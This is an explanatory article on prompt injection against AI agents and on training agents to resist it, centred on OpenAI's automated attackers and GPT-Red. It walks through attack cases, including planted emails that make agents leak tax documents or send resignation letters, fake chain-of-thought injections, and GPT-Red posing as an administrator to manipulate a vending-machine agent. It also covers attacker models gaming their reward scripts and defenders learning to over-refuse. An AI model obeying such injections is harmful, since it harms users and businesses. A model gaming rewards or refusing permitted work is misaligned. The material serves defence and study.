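# Reinforcement learning against automated attackers as a defence of AI agents against prompt injection

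## What prompt injection is and why AI agents are exposed to it

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model. The attacker uses text or an image to make the model follow the attacker's instructions instead of those of its user or developer. The attack is most dangerous against AI agents, which are language models that act through tools such as a browser, an email account or a terminal for running commands on a computer. An agent that follows an injected instruction may send money or delete files, whereas a chatbot would give a bad answer. Several AI laboratories now defend their agents by using a second AI model to create injections, then training the agent on them with reinforcement learning, a method of learning from scored attempts.

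OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), a post about the agent in the company's web browser, gives a hypothetical example. A user asks the agent to read their unread emails and summarise the key points. One email, sent by an attacker, contains an instruction to forward the user's tax documents to an address the attacker controls. The agent has to read this email to do its task, and if it follows the instruction, the attacker receives the documents.

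### How an agent works

A language model only produces text. It becomes an agent when a program turns some of that text into actions. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company's models should behave, explains the procedure. The model receives a conversation, which is a list of messages, including one that names the available tools. To use a tool, the model writes a message addressed to it. The program runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation as a new message and calls the model again with the longer conversation. This repeats until the model writes a message that ends its turn.

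In the tax case, the conversation begins with the user's request. The model writes a call to the email tool, and the program adds the text of an unread email to the conversation. This repeats until one of the added emails is the attacker's. The model's next message may then be a call to open another email or a call to forward the tax documents. Both are short pieces of text that name a tool and what to do with it, and in this bare form of the loop the program carries out whichever one it gets. The attacker only needs to know the user's email address, and doesn't need a password or a flaw in the email software.

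### Instructions and data in one stream

Before the model processes a conversation, software converts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. System settings, the user's request, the emails and the model's own earlier output all end up in what *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes as a single continuous stream. Special tokens, or tags, divide the stream and show where each part came from, so the attacker's email is labelled as the output of a tool. But nothing outside the model forces it to treat the labelled text only as data.

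Older software had a similar problem and largely solved it. In an SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a form field, and a carelessly written program passes them to the database, which executes them. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the data to the database separately, so that the database never runs the data as a command. David C argues that language models have no equivalent in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. A model predicts the next token from all the tokens so far and has no separate channel for commands. Training can teach it to give less weight to text inside a tool tag, but this is a learned tendency that clever text may overcome.

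Ye and colleagues measured how weak the tendency can be. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in different tags and trained a classifier on the model's internal activity, so that the classifier could learn only the effect of the tags. When they then placed text written in the manner of a user inside tool tags, the classifier still mostly identified it as the user's. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attack worked 2% of the time where the classifier found the least confusion of this kind and 70% of the time where it found the most. This correlation could have other causes, but when they reworded a related attack to keep its argument and remove its characteristic style, its success rate fell from 61% to 10%, which is good evidence that the style itself accounts for much of the attack's success.

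Opportunities for prompt injection have grown as AI products have developed. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (November 2025) explains that early AI systems held a conversation between one user and one AI, whereas a conversation today may include content from many sources. It compares injections to phishing emails that trick people into giving away their passwords. A browser agent can encounter hostile text in attachments, calendar invitations, shared documents, forum posts or any web page, and it can do much of what its user can do in a browser. In the same post, OpenAI said it had not yet seen attackers adopt prompt injection on a significant scale but expected them to put considerable effort into it.

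### Direct and indirect injection

In a direct prompt injection, a chat message contains text meant to override the higher-ranking instructions of the system or the developer. The person typing is usually the attacker. For example, a customer might try to talk a car dealer's sales bot into selling a car for one dollar, and the dealer would bear the loss.

An indirect prompt injection is hidden in third-party content that the agent reads while it works. In the tax case, for example, the user is the victim and may never see the injected text. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV so that a recruiter's AI system approves the application. The applicant can do this without access to that system.

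Some cases fall between the two. In one example from OpenAI's Model Spec, a user pastes a web article into the chat and asks for a summary to send to colleagues, without noticing that the article ends with a request to search the user's mailbox for social security numbers and forward them. A stranger wrote the request, but it arrives inside the user's own message. OpenAI wants the model to write the summary, point out the odd request and ask whether the user meant it.

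### The instruction hierarchy

The main rule for settling such conflicts is the instruction hierarchy, which Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI proposed in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024). They argued that language models treated every instruction as if it had full privileges, whereas operating systems give programs different privileges so that an untrusted one cannot take over the machine. The current order, given in OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026), is system messages, developer messages, user messages and tool outputs, from highest to lowest. A model should follow a lower-ranking instruction only if it does not conflict with a higher-ranking one. If it does conflict, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues proposed that the model should ignore the lower-ranking instruction if possible and otherwise refuse.

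Under this rule, the agent in the tax case should ignore the instruction to forward documents, which came from a tool, and finish the summary the user asked for. The Model Spec goes further and gives tool output no authority by default.

Users often want an agent to act on instructions it reads through a tool. Training models never to do so would be simpler, and the 2024 paper assumed this rule for browsing and tool use, but it would prevent an agent from doing tasks such as following the steps on a company's internal wiki. A user who asks for this gives the page some authority. If an attacker has altered the page so that one of the steps switches off two-factor authentication, the ranking of messages is not enough to decide what the model should do, and it has to judge whether the user would want that step. Models can also learn the hierarchy imperfectly, and OpenAI acknowledges that its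 production models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task from beginning to end, and a program or another model gives the attempt a numerical score, called the reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's internal weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely and those like the low-scoring ones less likely, and the process repeats with another task. In the tax case, an attempt would run from the user's request to the finished summary, and the agent would be rewarded for delivering the summary without forwarding anything. Nobody has to write out the correct steps, unlike in supervised fine-tuning, the main alternative, where the model imitates worked examples that someone has prepared.

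An agent rewarded only for not forwarding documents could earn full reward by refusing to open the mail. OpenAI calls this over-refusal and names it as the classic example of a shortcut that models learn. Its own training tasks for the instruction hierarchy are deliberately simple. A high-ranking message might allow only "yes" or "no" as an answer, while a lower-ranking message contains an attempt to get a different reply. A short script checks the result, because a judge model can make mistakes about whether the attack succeeded.

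### What a success rate means

A claim that an agent resists injection means little without a threat model, which states what the attacker can see and change and what counts as a successful attack. For the tax case, it might specify that the attacker can send one email, cannot alter the user's request or the system message, and never sees the agent's replies, and that the attack succeeds if a tax document reaches the attacker's address. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's paper on an AI model trained to find injections, assumes a stronger attacker. That attacker can change a single tool result or a few unprivileged files. It usually sees the user's latest message and the original content at the point of attack, and it can try its attack on the target model a limited number of times before submitting it.

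An attacker's access to the model also matters. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) distinguish three kinds of attacker: those who know everything about the model, including its weights; those who can query it and see the probabilities it assigns to possible outputs; and those who see only the finished text. They also insist on testing defences with adaptive attacks, which an attacker revises in response to the particular defence. A fixed list of old attacks is a much easier test. Using adaptive attacks, they broke 12 published defences, most of them more than 90% of the time.

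The attack success rate is the share of cases in which the attack works. It can be measured per attempt or per scenario, and the two are easy to confuse. A scenario is lost if at least one attempt in it succeeds, so the rate per scenario can be much higher. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. An attack that works in 4% of attempts would thus break about 64% of scenarios if the attacker had 25 tries at each. Real attempts are not independent, since a trick that fails once against a model will often fail again, but a low rate per attempt still offers little protection against an attacker who can send many emails.

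### From a name to a training problem

The term "prompt injection" dates from September 2022. Riley Goodside had shown that GPT-3, an OpenAI model, could follow a command in a text it was supposed to translate instead of translating it, even when the prompt included a warning about such tricks. The next day, *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) named the problem after SQL injection. Willison observed that developers were building products by joining their own instructions and a stranger's text into one string, and he hoped for a version of parameterised queries that would keep the two apart. In April 2023 he added that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the design of language models at the time.

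At that stage the attacker was still mostly the user. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. They showed that text on a web page, invisible to the human reader, could take control of Microsoft's Bing Chat when the user had the page open beside it, and they demonstrated other attacks on test applications built on GPT-4. They also warned that an assistant that can read mail, access personal data and send mail could leak that data on a stranger's instruction, much as in the tax case, and could spread the injection to other inboxes like a computer worm.

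Researchers then tried to remove this weakness through training. Two early methods, StruQ and SecAlign, fine-tuned models on known attacks. In their 2024 paper on the instruction hierarchy, Wallace and colleagues used a wider mix of training data, including some injections from a model trained with reinforcement learning to confuse its target. They reported large gains for GPT-3.5 Turbo, even on kinds of attack left out of the training, but thought their models were probably still vulnerable to powerful attacks.

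A model trained on a fixed collection of attacks can learn the collection instead of the principle. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) showed this with harmless text in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*. They put two ordinary exam questions into one prompt and tested a version of the open model Llama 3 that had undergone StruQ training. On a general-knowledge test, the model refused 6% of the questions placed first and 90% of those placed second. Without the training, it had refused only 4% of the second questions. Attacks in the training data tend to come late in the prompt, and the model had apparently learned to associate that position with attacks. Single words that are common in attacks also raised refusals of harmless requests by up to 50%, while other technical terms in the same position did not have this effect. Li and colleagues studied supervised fine-tuning on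 two families of open models, so their figures do not carry over directly to reinforcement learning at the large laboratories.

According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), an early injection could be as crude as a direct command planted in a Wikipedia article, but the most effective recent ones resemble social engineering, the manipulation that con artists use on people. One example from 2025 looked like a routine office email about a restructuring and was designed to make ChatGPT send an employee's personal details to an outside address. It worked in 50% of attempts when tested with one user request. Such an email contains few signs of an attack that a model that has learned to spot crude commands would recognise.

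In the GPT-Red paper, Wallace and colleagues describe the same weakness in reinforcement learning. They write that collections of attacks from human testers, prompted models and real incidents are limited in size, and that models quickly overfit to them, learning those particular attacks but remaining vulnerable to others. Laboratories therefore built automated attackers, which are AI models that keep producing new injections for the agent to train on.

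## How an automated attacker learns to find injections

OpenAI has publicly described two automated attackers, both language models that it trained with reinforcement learning to write prompt injections. One, from December 2025, attacks the agent in OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas browser. The other, GPT-Red, from July 2026, attacks many kinds of agent. During training, each attacker writes an injection, a program runs the defender model (the agent under attack) on it, and the attacker earns a reward if the defender carries out the attacker's goal.

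### The Atlas attacker

The Atlas attacker can test and revise an injection several times before it submits a final version. While it reasons, it proposes an injection and sends it to a simulator, which runs the browser agent as if it had encountered the injection in the middle of a task. The simulator returns a full trace of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker reads the trace, revises the injection and runs the simulation again.

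Suppose the attacker's goal is to steal the tax documents and its first email fails. A score would show only that no documents left the account. A trace could show whether the agent never opened the email, opened it but dismissed the request as suspicious, or began to comply but could not find the documents. Each failure calls for a different change to the attack. OpenAI names this richer feedback as one benefit of the loop, along with the attacker's ability to spend more computation on each attack.

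Outsiders cannot read the same traces, because OpenAI does not show users the agent's full reasoning. The company expects its access to the traces to raise the odds that its own attacker stays ahead of hostile ones. This access speeds up the search but doesn't make it complete, and an outsider can still find a working injection by luck or patience without knowing why it works.

OpenAI gives three reasons for using reinforcement learning. First, the attacks it worries about, such as getting an agent to make a bank transfer, take many steps, and the attacker finds out only at the end whether an attack has worked. Reinforcement learning suits rewards that come late and rarely, whereas supervised fine-tuning would need successful attacks to imitate. Second, OpenAI could train its most capable language models directly as attackers, so the attacker improves as those models do. Third, the method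 can use more computing power to search more, and it resembles the way human attackers adapt, by trying things and repeating what worked.

OpenAI published one of the automated attacker's finds as a demonstration. The attacker plants an email in a user's inbox with instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. Later, the user asks the agent to draft an out-of-office reply. The agent comes across the email during this task, treats the instructions as genuine and sends the resignation letter instead of writing the out-of-office reply.

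According to OpenAI, most earlier automated red-teaming had found simpler failures, such as making an agent produce a particular phrase or a single unintended tool call. The Atlas attacker could steer an agent through harmful tasks of tens or hundreds of steps, and it used some strategies that had not appeared in the company's human red-teaming or in outside reports. OpenAI's demonstration shows that such attacks exist, but the company published no comparison with another method and no success rate, so it is unknown how often the attacker finds them.

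### What GPT-Red can change and see

OpenAI published much more about GPT-Red. Wallace and colleagues wanted a red-teamer that would work on new models and new kinds of task without retraining. They also wanted its attacks to be feasible for a real attacker, so their threat model limits it to one tool response or a few unprivileged files. If the defender is searching the web, GPT-Red can replace one search result. If the defender is making slides, GPT-Red can add or alter a few less important files, such as downloaded market reports. It cannot change how a tool works or touch privileged files, such as a user's standing instructions for a coding agent.

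After one of its limited trial runs on the defender, GPT-Red sometimes sees everything the defender did, and it often sees the probabilities the defender assigned to its tokens. Wallace and colleagues call this black-box access because GPT-Red never sees the defender's weights. Nasr and colleagues distinguish three kinds of attacker, and GPT-Red is often closest to the one who can query a model and see its output probabilities. The threat model realistically limits what an attacker can change, but it lets the attacker see more than most outsiders can.

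For these trials, GPT-Red has a terminal and a tool that runs the defender. It writes an injection to a file and passes the file to the tool. The tool puts the injection in its assigned place, runs the defender and returns the results, including verdicts from judge models. GPT-Red can then edit the file instead of starting again, or write a program that generates and tests many variants.

Wallace and colleagues tested whether this kind of revision works better than simply making more attempts. They asked an internal model, not specially trained as an attacker, to make a GPT-5-series model break a rule given in a higher-ranking message. The attacker made either a number of independent attempts or the same number in sequence, seeing the result of each before writing the next. They measured the share of tasks in which at least one attempt worked. The sequential attacker did better with the same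 number of queries, especially when that number was large. This makes sense because independent attempts all have the same chance of success, while an attacker that learns from its failures can raise its chance on later attempts.

### How GPT-Red earns its reward

Each training attempt begins with a task for a defender, a place where untrusted content will enter, and a goal for GPT-Red. The goal might be to make the defender leak simulated private data, run untrusted code or delete a directory. GPT-Red first experiments with the defender, then submits one final injection. These experiments do not count towards the score.

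Before running the final injection, the training program checks that it fits the threat model. An injection that doesn't fit earns a reward of zero, even if it would have worked. If the injection is valid, the program inserts it and lets the defender continue. Scripts or judge models then check whether GPT-Red achieved its goal, which determines its reward. The defenders train at the same time, an arrangement known as self-play.

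The zero reward is there because reinforcement learning strengthens any behaviour that raises the score, including cheating. Without it, GPT-Red might learn to win by rewriting parts of the conversation that no outsider could reach, and such attacks would reveal little about real risks. Wallace and colleagues use both scripts and language models for the checks. A check might, for example, require an injection to fit the tool's normal output format or stay below a certain length.

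Wallace and colleagues judge these checks highly effective from their own inspection, but they give no error rate. Some loopholes remained in the tasks for direct injection, where they report that their attacker models commonly exploited ambiguities in a rule or in the script that scored it. The attacker can then earn a reward even though the defender has done nothing a person would call a failure.

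### Turning ordinary tasks into attack scenarios

An attacker meant to work anywhere needs a wide range of scenarios to practise on. Wallace and colleagues converted most of them from tasks that OpenAI already used to train its models in ordinary skills. While the defender works on such a task, the program interrupts a tool call and lets GPT-Red edit part of the result. For example, a task of summarising unread emails would become the tax case if GPT-Red wrote the body of one email.

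Converting existing tasks into attack scenarios saves the work of inventing each one and makes them resemble what agents really do. The original task still has a correct outcome, so the program can check whether the defender finished it as well as whether it resisted the attack. OpenAI can also convert the tasks it adds later to teach its models new skills.

The converted tasks cover web browsing, email and calendar services, tools defined by outside developers, and programming with local files and remote repositories. In some tasks, GPT-Red must deliver its injection as an image, which it makes with OpenAI's image generator. The image might be a banner advertisement on a web page or a scanned page among the documents the defender retrieves. An image that replaces a real document must preserve the facts the defender needs for the user's task. GPT-Red also trained on direct injections and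 on jailbreaks, which are attempts to get forbidden content out of a model.

GPT-Red's training started from the weights of GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time, and used a set of earlier models as defenders. It took roughly as much computation as the reinforcement learning for one of the company's recent GPT-5 production models. Wallace and colleagues give no absolute figure but describe it as the largest published reinforcement learning run for safety. They mixed in some of OpenAI's standard training tasks so that GPT-Red would remain honest and good at following instructions.

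Early in training, GPT-Red wrote crude commands to ignore previous instructions. Later it wrote text that resembles the defender's own reasoning, which the defender then treats as a conclusion it has already reached. Wallace and colleagues call this a fake chain of thought. According to OpenAI, such attacks succeeded about 95% of the time in direct injections against GPT-5.1, a model from 2025. GPT-Red may have discovered the idea without help, but human attackers had used it too, and Ye and colleagues found it independently while studying how models confuse the sources of text. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) identified 27 strategies among the entries to a public competition, and this one had the highest success rate.

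### GPT-Red against human red-teamers

Wallace and colleagues reused the scenarios of that competition to compare GPT-Red with people. They removed the human-written injection from each scenario and had GPT-Red write a new one, with GPT-5.1 as the defender. The scenarios and goals were not part of GPT-Red's training. OpenAI reported in its July 2026 announcement of GPT-Red that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for the human red-teamers.

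Wallace and colleagues ran the same test with GPT-5.5, which was not specially trained as an attacker. When it had to write a single injection without querying the defender, it did about as well as the humans. It did much better when it could query the defender, and GPT-Red did better still. GPT-Red also beat GPT-5.5 when both had made the same number of queries, and it tended to make more of them. Much of GPT-Red's lead over people therefore comes from being able to test injections on the defender, and its training adds to that lead.

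The 13% probably understates what people can do. Dziemian and colleagues explain that GPT-5.1 was added to the competition late, at the start of the second main wave, and received fewer attempts than the other models. Most scenarios also required contestants to conceal the attack, so an attempt failed if the agent took the harmful action but mentioned it in its final answer to the user. OpenAI ran GPT-Red on an internal copy of the competition and does not say whether that copy scored concealment the same way, or how many human attempts the 13% is based on.

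Contestants could see how the agent responded to an injection before they submitted it for judging. But they had limited time, which they could divide as they liked among 13 models and dozens of scenarios, while GPT-Red had to attack every scenario with GPT-5.1 as the target. The gap is large enough to be meaningful despite these differences. It is good evidence that GPT-Red can search many scenarios more thoroughly than a crowd of volunteers, but it does not show that GPT-Red is six times as skilled as an expert who concentrates on one target.

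Wallace and colleagues also tested whether GPT-Red's attacks work on models it did not train against. They collected attacks from its training run and replayed them on other GPT versions, including older ones up to GPT-5.2. The attacks succeeded more often against the earlier GPT-5 models, in some cases almost twice as often. An injection that GPT-Red develops against one model can therefore work on another, at least if that model is older and from the same company.

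### The vending machine and the coding agent

The competition scenarios were simulations. OpenAI also tested GPT-Red on a working system, Vendy, an AI agent built by Andon Labs that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. Vendy talks to customers on Slack, tracks stock, sets prices and orders new products. GPT-Red had three goals: to cut the price of an expensive item to the minimum of $0.50, to have Vendy order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and to cancel another customer's order.

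GPT-Red received a description of Vendy and a simulation that closely matched the real system. It tried many messages in the simulation and observed which tools the simulated agent used. It then attacked the real Vendy and achieved all three goals by posing as a trusted administrator. As with the car dealer's sales bot, the business that runs the agent would bear the loss. OpenAI disclosed the weaknesses, and new safeguards were being tested in July 2026.

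The case shows that an attack developed in simulation can work on a live agent whose exact design the attacker does not know. But this is only one case, and it depended on a good simulation. An ordinary attacker would have to build one or practise on the live agent, where the operator might notice the failed attempts.

A test on a coding agent shows more clearly what the training contributed. The attackers targeted Codex CLI, an OpenAI agent that works in a terminal, running on the small model GPT-5.4 mini. Wallace and colleagues prepared ten tasks in which the attacker had to make the agent leak data, and kept them out of GPT-Red's training. The attacker could choose which task to attempt next and apply what it had learned from one to another. They gave GPT-Red and an unmodified GPT-5.5 the same tools and ran each attacker three times.

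GPT-5.5 and GPT-Red did about equally well on the easier tasks. GPT-5.5 then stalled, while GPT-Red solved harder ones and found more successful attacks for the amount of text it generated. Since GPT-Red started out as GPT-5.5 and both had the same tools, its extra training most likely explains the difference. The size of the advantage is uncertain because there were only ten tasks and three runs, but the pattern fits the results from the competition scenarios.

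### What GPT-Red can miss

Wallace and colleagues caution that their results do not show that GPT-Red is better than human red-teamers in every respect. People may find new scenarios or whole classes of attack that GPT-Red does not explore. This is partly because someone else sets GPT-Red's goal and usually decides where its injection goes, and GPT-Red then searches for text or an image that works there. A human red-teamer can also notice that a product has an entry point nobody had thought of, or that two harmless features become dangerous together.

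GPT-Red also had less training on images, jailbreaks and attacks that build up over several conversation turns. The Next Web's *OpenAI built an AI super-hacker to break its own models* describes long exchanges and instructions inside images as GPT-Red's blind spots, and reports that human testers keep catching things it misses. The threat model leaves another gap. GPT-Red normally changes a single tool response, but an attacker who controls several web pages could spread an attack across them.

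OpenAI has continued to find new kinds of attack with GPT-Red. According to *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026), the company disclosed in September 2026 that GPT-Red had found injections that make an agent copy them into its own emails and files, though only in simulation.

### Why OpenAI keeps the attacker internal

OpenAI does not offer GPT-Red to customers or outside researchers. Its training deliberately gave it harmful abilities, which anyone with access could use against other people's agents. Its attacks on older models would be especially useful to criminals, since businesses may keep running agents on those models after more robust ones come out. For the same reason, OpenAI keeps GPT-Red separate from the models it deploys, which learn to resist the attacks without having to learn how to write them.

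Wallace and colleagues have published the general method, so keeping the model secret does not stop others from training a similar one. The Next Web reports that Chris Choquette-Choo, a lead author on the GPT-Red paper, said this would not be trivial. Most groups lack the computing power to train a full-scale copy. A less powerful attacker might still be useful to a criminal, since GPT-5.5 did well in the competition scenarios with only the ability to query its target.

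Keeping GPT-Red internal also makes OpenAI's results hard to check. Outside researchers cannot run it on the competition scenarios under the conditions the human contestants faced, or compare it with human experts who have the same access to the defender. The published evidence of its strength comes from OpenAI's own tests, mostly against OpenAI models.

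## How agents are trained against the attacker

An automated attacker makes an agent safer only if the agent learns from the attacks. Researchers call this adversarial training, and developed it for image classifiers before applying it to language models. An attacker could make a classifier mislabel a photograph by changing its pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers added these altered photographs to the training data with their correct labels, and the classifier learned to resist some of the changes.

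### The aim as a formula

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the aim of this training as one formula:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\,\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

Here θ stands for the model's weights, which training can change. Each example is an input x with its correct answer y, drawn from a distribution D. For an image classifier, x is a picture and y is its label. The attacker changes the input by δ, chosen from the set S of allowed changes, which represents the threat model. The loss L grows as the model's answer gets worse.

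The maximum is the loss on one example under the most damaging change in S. E averages this worst-case loss over all the examples. The minimum means that training aims to find the weights that make this average as low as possible.

In the tax case, x is the user's request together with the mailbox, and y is a finished summary with no documents forwarded. The change δ is the attacker's email, and S is the set of emails the attacker can send under the threat model. The plus sign stands for putting the email in the mailbox. The loss could be 1 if the agent forwards the documents or fails to deliver the summary, and 0 otherwise. If the value of the formula were 0, the agent would do its task correctly no matter which email in S the attacker sent.

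A low value is attractive because it covers every permitted attack, including those nobody has thought of, but calculating it requires finding the worst attack on each example. For images, Mądry and colleagues searched for that attack with projected gradient descent, which uses the classifier's own weights. The search calculates which small pixel changes would raise the loss fastest, makes them, moves the picture back inside S if the changes took it outside, and repeats. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several pictures, and it ended at similar losses every time. They took this as evidence that the search comes close to finding the worst attack of this type, although they could not rule out rare changes that do much more damage. Even after this training, their network for CIFAR10, a standard collection of small photographs, classified only 46% of the photographs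 correctly under the strongest attack they tried.

This kind of search is much harder with text. A pixel can become slightly brighter, but a word can only give way to another word, and the number of possible emails is astronomically large. Laboratories therefore use a learned attacker in place of the maximum. Call the attacker model A, and let A(x) be the injection it writes for task x. Since A(x) is only one of the many injections in S, the loss it causes cannot exceed the maximum:

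$$L(\theta,\, x+A(x),\, y)\;\le\;\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)$$

Training on the attacker's injections lowers the agent's loss on those injections, while security depends on its worst-case loss over all possible injections. Suppose the agent resists every email the attacker writes but would obey one in a style the attacker never tries. The training loss is then 0, but the worst-case loss is still 1. A stronger attacker narrows this gap, which is the main reason to use so much computation on one. Mądry and colleagues describe training against several attacks at once as a more exhaustive approximation of the maximum loss.

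### One round of self-play

The worst attack on an agent changes as the agent's weights change. A malicious email that used to work may fail, and another may become more dangerous. Self-play deals with this by training the attacker and defender models at the same time. For GPT-Red, Wallace and colleagues started both from models that already reason in writing before they answer, then repeated the same training round many times.

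A round begins when the training program samples a task, which consists of a conversation, a set of starting files and one of several defenders. If it samples the tax case, it might then choose the body of one email as where the attack goes and forwarding the tax documents as the goal.

GPT-Red tries out drafts and submits one email. If the email fits the threat model, the program inserts it and restarts the defender from the moment the defender reads it. Every valid attack therefore reaches the defender, whereas an agent working freely might never open the email.

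The defender runs until it finishes the task or stops without finishing. Scripts or judge models check whether the tax documents left the account and whether the user got a proper summary, and the program converts the results into one reward for each model. The training algorithm then updates the weights of GPT-Red and the defender, each from its own attempt, and the next round uses the updated models.

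### Four outcomes and their rewards

The defender in the tax case can forward the documents or keep them private, and it can deliver the summary or not. Wallace and colleagues do not publish the numbers they used as rewards. They do explain that a defender should ignore the injection and also complete its original task, and that GPT-Red is rewarded for achieving its own goal within the rules. The simplest scheme that fits this description uses only ones and zeros:

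| | Agent delivers the summary | Agent does not deliver the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Agent forwards the documents | Attacker 1, defender 0 | Attacker 1, defender 0 |
| Agent keeps the documents private | Attacker 0, defender 1 | Attacker 0, defender 0 |

Suppose a defender opens the mail, resists 90% of the attacks and writes a good summary whenever it resists. Its average reward is 0.9. A defender that refuses to open any mail is never hijacked but never helps, so its average is 0. If the reward depended only on resistance, the refusing defender would average 1 and the useful one 0.9, so reinforcement learning would push the agent towards refusing. If the reward depended only on the summary, an agent could forward the documents, write the summary and get full reward. This is the worst of the four outcomes for the user, because a normal-looking summary gives them no reason to suspect anything.

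Partial credit for refusing is risky. Suppose the agent receives a reward of 0.5 for keeping the documents private without delivering the summary. A defender that reads the mail still does better, earning 0.9 on average. But if the attacker discovers a new trick and the defender's resistance drops to 40%, reading the mail earns only 0.4 on average, less than the 0.5 for refusing. The agent would then learn to refuse when it should be learning to recognise the trick.

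The scheme in the table also treats a leak and an unfinished summary as equally bad for the defender, though most users would much rather go without a summary than have their tax documents leaked. A designer could add a penalty c for forwarding the documents. A defender that resists attacks with probability p then earns an average of p − (1 − p)c for reading the mail, and still earns 0 for refusing. Reading is the better policy only if c is less than p/(1 − p), which is 9 for a defender that resists 90% of attacks. A designer who wants a harsher penalty needs a more resistant agent first, or the agent will learn to refuse to read the mail.

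The attacker gets no reward when the agent merely fails to deliver the summary. Otherwise, it could get reward by making the task impossible, for example by filling the mailbox with nonsense, and the defender would learn little about injections.

Direct injections are simpler. When a system message forbids the defender from revealing a PIN and the attacker tries to extract it, the defender either reveals it or doesn't. Wallace and colleagues often make the rewards in such cases symmetrical, so that one side's gain is the other's loss.

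### Frozen attackers and learning attackers

Training two models takes more compute than training one, so it matters whether the attacker has to learn. Wallace and colleagues tested this in a small, controlled experiment with direct injections. The attacker started as an internal "helpful-only" model, which lacked the usual training to refuse harmful requests, and the defender was one of the smaller GPT-5 models. In the first arrangement, the attacker was frozen, meaning its weights never changed, and was prompted to write injections. In the second, the frozen attacker could also query the defender and revise its injections. In the third, the attacker trained through self-play.

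Wallace and colleagues then measured how well the defenders resisted direct injections in held-out tests. Those trained against a self-play attacker improved fastest and ended up the most robust. The results are shown only as curves, so the size of this advantage is less clear than its direction.

A plausible reason for this result is that a frozen attacker has a limited repertoire, so further rounds add little once the defender has learned to resist it. Queries help the attacker improve one injection, but unlike a learning attacker, it starts the next task with the same weights and has to rediscover what worked.

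The experiment doesn't show which benefit of self-play matters more: the attacker's greater skill or its continued adaptation to the defender's current weaknesses. To separate the two, one could train an attacker through self-play, freeze it and then use it on a new defender. Wallace and colleagues do not include this arrangement in their comparison, although it resembles the one OpenAI used for its product.

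During self-play, the attack success rate repeatedly rose when the attacker found an approach that worked, then fell when the defender learned to resist it and the attacker had to find another. The rate at any one moment is therefore a poor measure of progress, since a defender can improve while the attacker improves just as quickly.

A more informative test is to compare saved copies of the two models from different stages of training. Wallace and colleagues ran attackers from each stage against defenders from every stage, and the later attackers were almost always better against all of them. This is good evidence that the attacker was accumulating skill, because if it had only been cycling through the same strategies, it would have lost the ability to beat older defenders.

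An attacker trained against a fixed defender learned to beat that defender but did worse against others. It was also more likely to suffer mode collapse, where it repeats a few tricks. In early experiments, self-play with only one defender often led to mode collapse as well. With many defenders, each robust to different attacks, no single trick works on all of them, so the attacker gets more reward by probing each one for its particular weakness.

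To check this, Wallace and colleagues trained an early version of GPT-Red against nine frozen defenders, then tried the injections it had found for each one on the other eight. The injections did not always work on the other defenders, so the attacker had evidently learned to adapt its attacks to each model. The test doesn't show how many kinds of attack the attacker never tried.

### From GPT-Red to GPT-5.6

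The defenders in GPT-Red's self-play came from earlier models, up to GPT-5.5, and were used to make GPT-Red a better attacker. OpenAI trained the production model, GPT-5.6, in a separate step, using reinforcement learning on a wide range of ordinary and safety tasks. Wallace and colleagues added a set of injections that GPT-Red had generated. They do not describe any further learning by GPT-Red at this stage. In the formula, θ was now GPT-5.6's weights and the attacker A stayed fixed.

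With this separation, OpenAI trains the attacker once and can use its injections for several models. The engineers who train the production model also don't have to keep two learning models in balance while teaching one of them to write code and browse the web. But a fixed attacker cannot adapt its methods to what GPT-5.6 learns. If GPT-5.6 learns to resist every injection in the set but keeps some other weakness, this step provides no training signal to correct it.

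OpenAI compensates by repeating the whole process. Since GPT-5.2, it has trained its models on attacks from earlier versions of GPT-Red, and each more robust model can then be used to train a stronger attacker. The attacker and the defender still adapt to each other, but from one release to the next instead of from round to round.

For one of their tests, Wallace and colleagues ranked GPT-Red's injections by how often they succeeded against a defender, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for the evaluation. This makes the test harder, though GPT-5.6 might have learned more from training on the stronger half.

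It is uncertain how much of GPT-5.6's robustness comes from GPT-Red. Wallace and colleagues compare GPT-5.6 with older models, which also differ in general ability and in the rest of their training. They do not report results for a copy of GPT-5.6 trained without GPT-Red's injections, which would isolate the effect of those injections. The controlled experiment makes it likely that GPT-Red contributed substantially, but it does not measure the size of that contribution.

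### Training against every earlier attacker

*Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Agent Safety* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at Google, describes a smaller system, ARLAS, in much more detail. The researchers trained an attacker and an agent together, starting both from the same open model, either Gemma 3 (12 billion parameters) or Qwen3 (14 billion). The agent did tasks in BrowserGym, a simulated web environment where it read pages as text. Its prompt contained an invented user's personal details, such as a password. At every step, the attacker added an injection to a random line of the page to try to make the agent reveal those details.

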